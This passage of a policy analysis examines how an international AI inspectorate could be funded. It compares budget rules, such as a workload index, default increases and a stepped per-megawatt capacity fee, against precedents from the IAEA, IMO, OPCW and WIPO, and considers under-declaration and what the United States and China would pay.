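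Another difference is that a trained AI model is software, which people can copy and move without leaving anything for an inspector to count. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* answers that developing a leading model still requires very expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. That is a good reason to inspect data centres before and during training, but inspections help less after someone has copied the finished model, and a larger inspection budget could not recover the copy.

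The inspectorate would need specialists who could earn far more in industry. Epoch AI describes the pay that Meta offered leading researchers in 2025 as "enormous". Inspectors who analysed chips and training runs would have skills that AI companies want, even if not all of them were leading researchers. If salaries made up 74% of the budget, as they do at the IAEA, and rose by 6% a year while the price adjustment was 2%, the inspectorate would lose about 2.8% of its purchasing power each year. That is a larger effect than growth in nuclear material has on the IAEA. An inspectorate that used the UN's common pay scales could not offer such raises, so it might have unfilled posts instead of higher costs.

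### Money and the two largest payers

Rich countries could easily afford an inspectorate on the scale of the IAEA's. The IAEA's verification budget for 2026 is roughly $200 million, while annual capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion, about 5,000 times as much. Epoch AI has estimated the capital cost of the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle at $35 billion, enough to pay for about 175 years of nuclear verification at the 2026 rate. An AI inspectorate that started with $200 million and doubled its spending every year would take more than five years to reach 1% of the industry's current annual capital spending.

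But companies make most of that investment, while governments would pay the inspectorate's assessed contributions. The IAEA's history shows that governments can resist even small increases.

The United States and China would also have different interests in funding an AI inspectorate than they have in funding the IAEA. Much of what they pay the IAEA funds inspections in other countries. But according to Epoch AI, 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If an AI inspectorate used a scale of contributions like the IAEA's, these two countries would be its largest payers, and they would mostly be funding inspections of themselves and each other.

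This could make them more willing to pay, since each would want to know what the other was doing. But a flat budget limits inspections of both, so a government that wanted fewer inspectors in its own data centres could support a flat budget in the name of efficiency. Other members would struggle to tell whether that government was trying to save money or avoid scrutiny.

AMC Insights tries to reduce the influence of powerful states by letting unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. It notes that governments often do not request special inspections when a great power protects the suspected violator. Automatic triggers would remove the need for an accuser, but the number of inspections would then depend on the number of alarms. Under a flat budget, every extra alarm would take inspectors away from routine visits.

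In Gan's model, an agreement is possible only if the necessary monitoring costs each country no more than it gains from cooperating, so the country that gains less relative to its costs sets the limit. In his main example, monitoring initially costs each country about 57% of its gain, and doubling that cost makes an agreement impossible from the start. The example probably exaggerates the importance of money, because inspections cost little compared with the AI industry. But Gan leaves out the security risk of letting a rival learn about a country's most advanced data centres. A government worried about espionage might refuse inspections even if someone else paid for them.

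## Which budget rules would let an AI inspectorate grow with its work?

An AI inspectorate could charge its members a yearly fee for each megawatt of AI capacity they declare, so that its income rises as they build more data centres. The fee should fall as inspections become cheaper, and assessed contributions should cover any shortfall. Most alternatives either leave the size of the budget to a vote or protect an increase without setting its size, and no rule can raise money from a government that refuses to pay.

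| Rule | Does income rise with the work without a new vote? | Who could stop an increase? | Leverage for those inspected | Limit on costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload index | Yes, if the treaty contains the formula | Enough members to amend the treaty | They can under-declare | A yearly deduction for efficiency |
| Default increase | Yes, up to the default amount | A large majority | Little, unless they are also the main payers | Members can vote the increase down |
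| Minimum coverage | Only if members must fund it | Members voting on the budget | They can split sites to stay below a size limit | Members fund only the minimum |
| Separate verification budget | No | Members voting on the budget | No change | Members see the cost of inspections on its own |
| Fee on capacity | Yes | Governments that refuse to pay or collect it | High if a few operators or states pay most of it | A fee that steps down |

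### Linking the budget to the amount of work

An index would raise the budget each year by a formula based on a published measure of the inspectors' work. In 1993, GAO unsuccessfully proposed exempting new safeguards obligations from zero real growth, which would have had a similar effect.

How much a budget grows with an inspectorate's work depends heavily on how that work is measured. In its 1990 forecasts, the IAEA expected the number of installations under safeguards to rise by 9% between 1991 and 2000, inspection effort by 26%, and the cost of safeguards by 15% before inflation. A budget tied to the number of installations would have provided too little money, and one tied to inspection effort would have provided too much.

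Effort grew faster than the number of installations because some facilities need far more inspection than others. In the forecast for 1991, a reprocessing plant took about 200 units of effort, probably person-days, while a power reactor took 14. The IAEA expected effort to rise by 12.5% in 1998, mainly because of extra work at eight reprocessing plants, while the number of installations would rise by less than 1%. An AI index would likewise have to give a large training site more weight than a warehouse of old chips.

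Costs grew more slowly than effort because accounting, development and management cost about the same however many inspections took place. A straight line through the forecasts for 1991 and 2000 gives

cost = $24 million + $3,065 × inspection effort

The IAEA also forecast what safeguards would cost if more countries accepted them in full. For 2000 the formula gives $80.1 million in that case, and the IAEA's own figure was $80 million. The close match may only reflect how the agency made its forecasts, but it suggests that about 58% of the 1991 budget varied with the work. An index could allow for this with

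B′ = B(1 + a)(1 + vw − e)

where B is the previous budget, a the price adjustment, v the share of costs that varies with the work, w the growth in work and e a yearly deduction for efficiency. If v is 58%, the work grows by 25% and e is 3%, the budget rises by 11.5% in real terms. Members would have to recalculate v from time to time, because the costs that vary take up more of the budget as the work grows.

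If members adopt the formula by an ordinary resolution, they can suspend it at the next budget. A formula in the treaty would be safer, but a mistake in it could last for decades. The IAEA's amendment on two-year budgets shows how slowly governments ratify even a minor change. The treaty could instead require the budget to rise and fall with the workload and let the governing body revise the formula's weights.

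### Default increases, minimums and separate budgets

Under a default increase, the budget would rise by a set amount unless a large majority rejected it. The World Trade Organization uses a similar rule in trade disputes, where members adopt a ruling unless they all agree not to. Suppose an organisation has 193 members, all of them vote, and approving a budget takes two thirds. Then 65 states can block an increase. Under a default increase that takes two thirds to reject, the same number could protect it, and the Geneva Group's 18 members would need 111 other states to vote with them to stop it.

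A default increase would remove much of the power that large contributors get from consensus, but they could still withhold their dues. If the largest contributor ignored the increase, it would add to that member's arrears and fund few inspections. Members would also lack the reassurance they had with the WHO's staged increases, which they could refuse at each stage.

It would also be very unusual for governments to agree to a default increase, even one of 5% a year. According to Chernikov and colleagues, assessed contributions across the UN system rose less than 4% in 12 years, from $13.3 billion in 2011 to $13.8 billion in 2023, while voluntary contributions nearly doubled to $46.8 billion. Yet a 5% increase would soon fall behind work that grew by 25%. The rule would work best if an index set the size of the increase, which then took effect by default.

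A treaty could also fix a minimum amount of inspection, such as two visits a year to every large site. It would also have to require members to fund that minimum, because the IAEA's members froze its budget even though it has a legal duty to inspect. If there were 1,100 large sites and each visit cost $50,000, the minimum would cost $110 million a year.

A budget rule could require enough funding for inspectors to have a minimum chance of detecting a forbidden training run. Funding would then grow with the world's total compute, because inspectors would need to sample more chips. A rule based on a minimum number of visits would not provide more money when a site triples in size, and it would be easier to meet with short, superficial visits. Under either rule, members might treat the minimum as the most they needed to fund.

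A separate verification budget would address the link with technical cooperation that made safeguards so expensive to expand. The IAEA calculates safeguards dues separately, but its members still negotiate them as part of one regular budget. An inspectorate that only did verification would have no other programme whose funding had to rise alongside it. It would still need a vote for every increase, and countries with few data centres might see little reason to support one.

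### Organisations that charge by size or activity

Since 1959, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that sets rules for shipping, has used the size of members' merchant fleets to divide its costs among them. IMO's *Apportionment of Expenses Among Member States* (1959) charged each member a small fixed payment plus one share for every 1,000 tons of shipping.

IMO's *Apportionment of Expenses Among Member States* (1991) divides 2.94% of expenses equally among member states. Another 10% to 12.5%, depending on how one reads the clause, is divided by broad bands of the UN scale. The remaining 85% to 87.5% is divided by tonnage, with one share for every 1,000 tons above the first 50,000.

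This formula divides the budget among members but does not make it grow. The IMO's Assembly, in which all members vote, sets the total every two years. For 2026, IMO members owe £38.1 million. Assuming a world fleet of 1.6 billion tons, the tonnage part comes to about £20 per 1,000 tons. If every country's fleet doubled, the charge would fall to about £10 per 1,000 tons and the IMO would receive the same amount. Cuba proposed something similar for safeguards in 1990, suggesting that each state's contribution could depend partly on its nuclear capacity and days of inspection. That too would have changed who paid without guaranteeing a larger total.

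An AI inspectorate would need to fix the charge per unit and let the total vary. The IMO is still a useful precedent because its members accept dues based on a physical measure, and nearly all of them pay. The IMO collected 99.1% of its dues for 2025, according to its *Financial Report and Audited Financial Statements*, while the IAEA ended that year with unpaid dues equal to 28% of its regular budget.

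The reason may be enforcement rather than the tonnage formula. IMO members can lose their vote if they are more than a year in arrears, compared with two years at the IAEA. Those seeking a seat on the IMO Council must have paid what they owe or agreed a payment schedule. Members adopted these rules in 1991 in the same package as the formula. Some members that owe money still avoid the penalties. Lloyd's List's *The Daily View* reported in November 2025 that Russia owed £370,000 but kept its vote because it had paid everything due before 2024. Russia said that sanctions had stopped its bank transfers.

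The income of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) comes closer to growing with its work. More than nine tenths of it is from fees, mostly paid by people and companies that use WIPO's international patent and trademark systems. More applications bring in more money without a new vote on members' dues, for which governments choose their own contribution class. But applicants pay because they want WIPO's services, while data-centre operators gain little from an inspection, so governments would have to make them pay.

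Under Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that possesses chemical weapons pays for destroying them and for the OPCW's checks on their storage and destruction, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise. If the Council lets two states rely mainly on checking each other, all members share the cost of the OPCW's additional checks. A similar exception could matter to the United States and China if they inspected each other's data centres and wanted an international body to confirm the results.

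Payments by possessor states rise when inspectors have more destruction to watch and almost disappear when it ends, as the OPCW has found. An AI inspectorate that depended on similar payments would need another source of income for work that continued after an operator closed a site or switched off its chips.

### A fee of $20,000 per megawatt

If members declared 10 gigawatts of AI capacity and paid $20,000 a year for each megawatt, the inspectorate would receive $200 million a year. If declared capacity grew to 40 gigawatts, the same fee would raise $800 million, while a zero real growth budget would stay at $200 million in real terms.

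The fee would be small for an operator. At an assumed electricity price of $50 per megawatt-hour, one megawatt of continuous power costs $438,000 a year, so the fee would add less than 5% to the electricity bill. A site with 10,000 H100 chips, which needs about 10 megawatts, would pay $200,000, or $20 a chip.

But $800 million could be far more than the inspectorate needed. If its costs followed the pattern in the IAEA's 1990 forecasts, with 58% varying with capacity, four times the capacity would cost $548 million to inspect. The fee could therefore step down. In this example it is $20,000 per megawatt for the first 10 gigawatts, $12,000 for the next 10 and $8,000 for any more:

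| Declared capacity | ZRG budget | Flat fee | Stepped fee | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | $200m | $200m | $200m | $200m |
| 20 GW | $200m | $400m | $320m | $316m |
| 40 GW | $200m | $800m | $480m | $548m |

All figures are at constant prices. At 40 gigawatts the stepped fee leaves a gap of $68 million, which the inspectorate could close by cutting its capacity-related costs by 15%. The steps should apply to total world capacity, with every operator paying the same average rate. If they applied to each operator separately, a large company would pay less per megawatt than a small one.

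The inspectorate could instead recalculate the fee every year by dividing its audited costs by declared capacity. That would avoid large surpluses and shortages, but an inefficient inspectorate could pass all its costs on to the payers. Steps that members agree on in advance give managers more reason to save, though they could leave the inspectorate short of money if inspections turned out harder than expected.

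Power use is also an imperfect measure of the inspectorate's work. If the world's AI capacity grew as fast as the leading AI supercomputers for two years, its power use would grow fourfold, from 10 gigawatts to 40, and its computing power more than sixfold. If inspection work grew as fast as computing power, and 58% of costs still varied with the work, inspections would cost about $809 million. That is slightly more than the flat fee would raise and far more than the $480 million from the stepped fee. If the work depended mainly on the number of sites and grew by 25% a year, inspections would cost about $265 million, and even the stepped fee would raise far too much. Members would probably have to start with a provisional fee and correct it after a few years of inspections.

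The fee should depend on a site's installed capacity rather than its electricity use, because inspectors might still have to check that idle chips have stayed off.

Assessed contributions could pay for the first years and cover any later shortfall. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea has a comparable rule for the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining. Members pay its administrative costs until it has enough income from other sources. They were still paying in 2026 (International Seabed Authority, 2026), so an AI inspectorate should not give up its right to assessed contributions before the fees arrive.

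### Could payers under-declare their capacity?

A fee gives operators and governments a reason to declare less than they have. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which pay for damage from tanker spills, face the same problem because they charge companies for the oil they receive. Companies pay if they receive more than 150,000 tonnes a year, and governments report the amounts (IOPC Funds 2025). Each member of the Supplementary Fund, which provides extra compensation, has to pay for at least one million tonnes, even if its companies received less. An AI inspectorate could set a similar minimum, so that a member would still pay something if it declared nothing.

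The financial gain from hiding capacity would be small. Hiding a 100-megawatt site would save its operator $2 million a year in fees, while the site's 100,000 chips would cost $2.5 billion at an assumed $25,000 each. An operator that hid such a site would more likely want to avoid inspection than to save on the fee, so the fee would add little to its reason to cheat. But under a fee, each hidden site would also leave the inspectorate with less money to find others.

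A penalty could remove the financial gain. If inspectors have a chance q of finding hidden capacity and then charge k times the unpaid fee, hiding it does not pay when

qk > 1

If the chance of discovery were 20%, the penalty would have to be more than five times the fee. The penalty helps only if the host government enforces it, and no realistic fine would deter a government that was hiding a military programme.

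An index also has the opposite weakness, because the inspectorate would receive more money if it overstated its work. Another body should therefore compile the measure, preferably from several sources, such as chip sales, electricity records and satellite images. Even honest estimates can differ. Epoch AI's two figures for the Colossus 2 site in November 2026 were 300 megawatts apart, a difference that would change the site's yearly fee by $6 million.

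Definitions also need revising. After using tonnage for more than 60 years, the IMO found inconsistent wording in the rules behind its calculation. IMO's *Council, 134th session (C 134), 7 to 11 July 2025* (2025) describes a draft resolution to make the calculation more precise. Megawatts of AI capacity would be harder to define, because members would have to decide whether to count cooling equipment, empty halls and chips that can also do other work.

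### Who would pay, and would they agree?

A capacity fee would cost the United States more than a UN-style scale and China less. If declared capacity had the same distribution as new AI compute since 2022, with 72% in the United States and 10% in China, the two countries' payments at different sizes of budget would be:

| | UN-style scale, $200m | Capacity fee, $200m | Capacity fee, $800m |
|---|---|---|---|
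| United States | $50m | $144m | $576m |
| China | $40m | $20m | $80m |

The first column uses shares of 25% and 20%, close to what the two countries owe the IAEA. An inspectorate funded by a capacity fee would depend on one country for nearly three quarters of its income, a much greater risk than the IAEA faces. The IMO avoids this problem because its largest payers are countries that register many ships. The United States cannot be one of the top six, because together they hold more than half of the world's tonnage but produce only 0.5% of world GDP (Hemmings, *And we want the IMO to solve climate change?*).

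Hemmings, who campaigned for cleaner transport, objects that relying on tonnage for both funding and governance hampers the IMO's work on climate change. He is warning about the influence of those who pay, but tonnage also affects the IMO outside its budget, so funding may not be the main cause of the problem.

Mixing the two bases would reduce dependence on the United States. If half of the first $200 million came from a UN-style scale and half from the capacity fee, the American share would be about 49% and the Chinese share 15%. The inspectorate's income would then rise more slowly as capacity grew. A reserve equal to a year's American payments would also help, but under the pure fee members would have to raise $144 million for it.

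Governments would have to choose whether companies pay the fee directly to the inspectorate or governments pay it and recover the money from the companies. Direct payment could spare the United States a yearly vote in Congress, which has tried to cap assessed contributions, but it would make the inspectorate depend on the companies it inspects. If governments paid, inspectors would not have to pursue companies for payment, but each government could withhold its country's entire share. In either case, the fee should go into a common fund, and the amount a company pays should not affect who inspects it.

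Recent American policy suggests that the United States would resist a charge on companies. It supported zero nominal growth at the OPCW in 2025 and opposed an IMO plan to charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions. After an IMO meeting on the plan failed that October, Lloyd's List reported anger at the United States. ENGINE's *IMO majority holds firm on GHG pricing and fund* reports that in later talks 38 states wanted a central fund or something like it and 17 wanted none. A charge on companies still needs governments' consent, but the United States might see more value in a fee that paid for inspections in China than in one that funded climate policy.

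China's interests are less clear. It would pay less under a capacity fee, which is a reason to support one, and the Group of 77 and China have said that the IAEA's frozen budget is too small. But China was one of the IAEA's largest debtors in 2023, and a lower fee would not make up for inspections it considered a security risk.

Faster enforcement would help with governments that are merely slow to pay. Chernikov and colleagues report that charging interest on late dues has helped at the International Telecommunication Union and the Universal Postal Union. An AI inspectorate could combine interest with the IMO's one-year limit on voting while in arrears. Neither measure would do much to sway a government prepared to lose its vote.

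### Who would control the spending?

Rising income does not guarantee more inspections if members still set the spending limit. IMO's *Results-Based Budget for the 2024-2025 Biennium* (2024) set spending at £83.7 million and used £10.5 million of other income and savings to reduce what members owed. An AI inspectorate's members could do the same with its fees and keep total spending flat. The treaty would therefore have to let the spending limit rise with the workload index.

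Letting the budget grow with the work would remove one of the few checks on waste. Members could replace that check by reviewing the inspectorate's spending and having independent auditors compare the cost of similar inspections from year to year. They could also limit annual budget growth, although a 10% limit would be too low if the work grew by 25%.

Surpluses are easier to handle. Most UN agencies that rely on assessed contributions return unspent money to their members, as Chernikov and colleagues explain. An AI inspectorate could first fill its reserve, then use the rest to reduce the next year's fee. If members owed refunds to companies, the inspectorate should base them on what each company paid and never on its inspection results.

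Members would also need to review the whole formula every few years, because nobody can predict the cost of AI inspections well enough to set the formula permanently. The IAEA's 2003 increase ended in 2007 with no rule to continue it. A better rule would keep the existing formula in force until members agreed on a new one, so that a failed negotiation did not bring back a flat budget.
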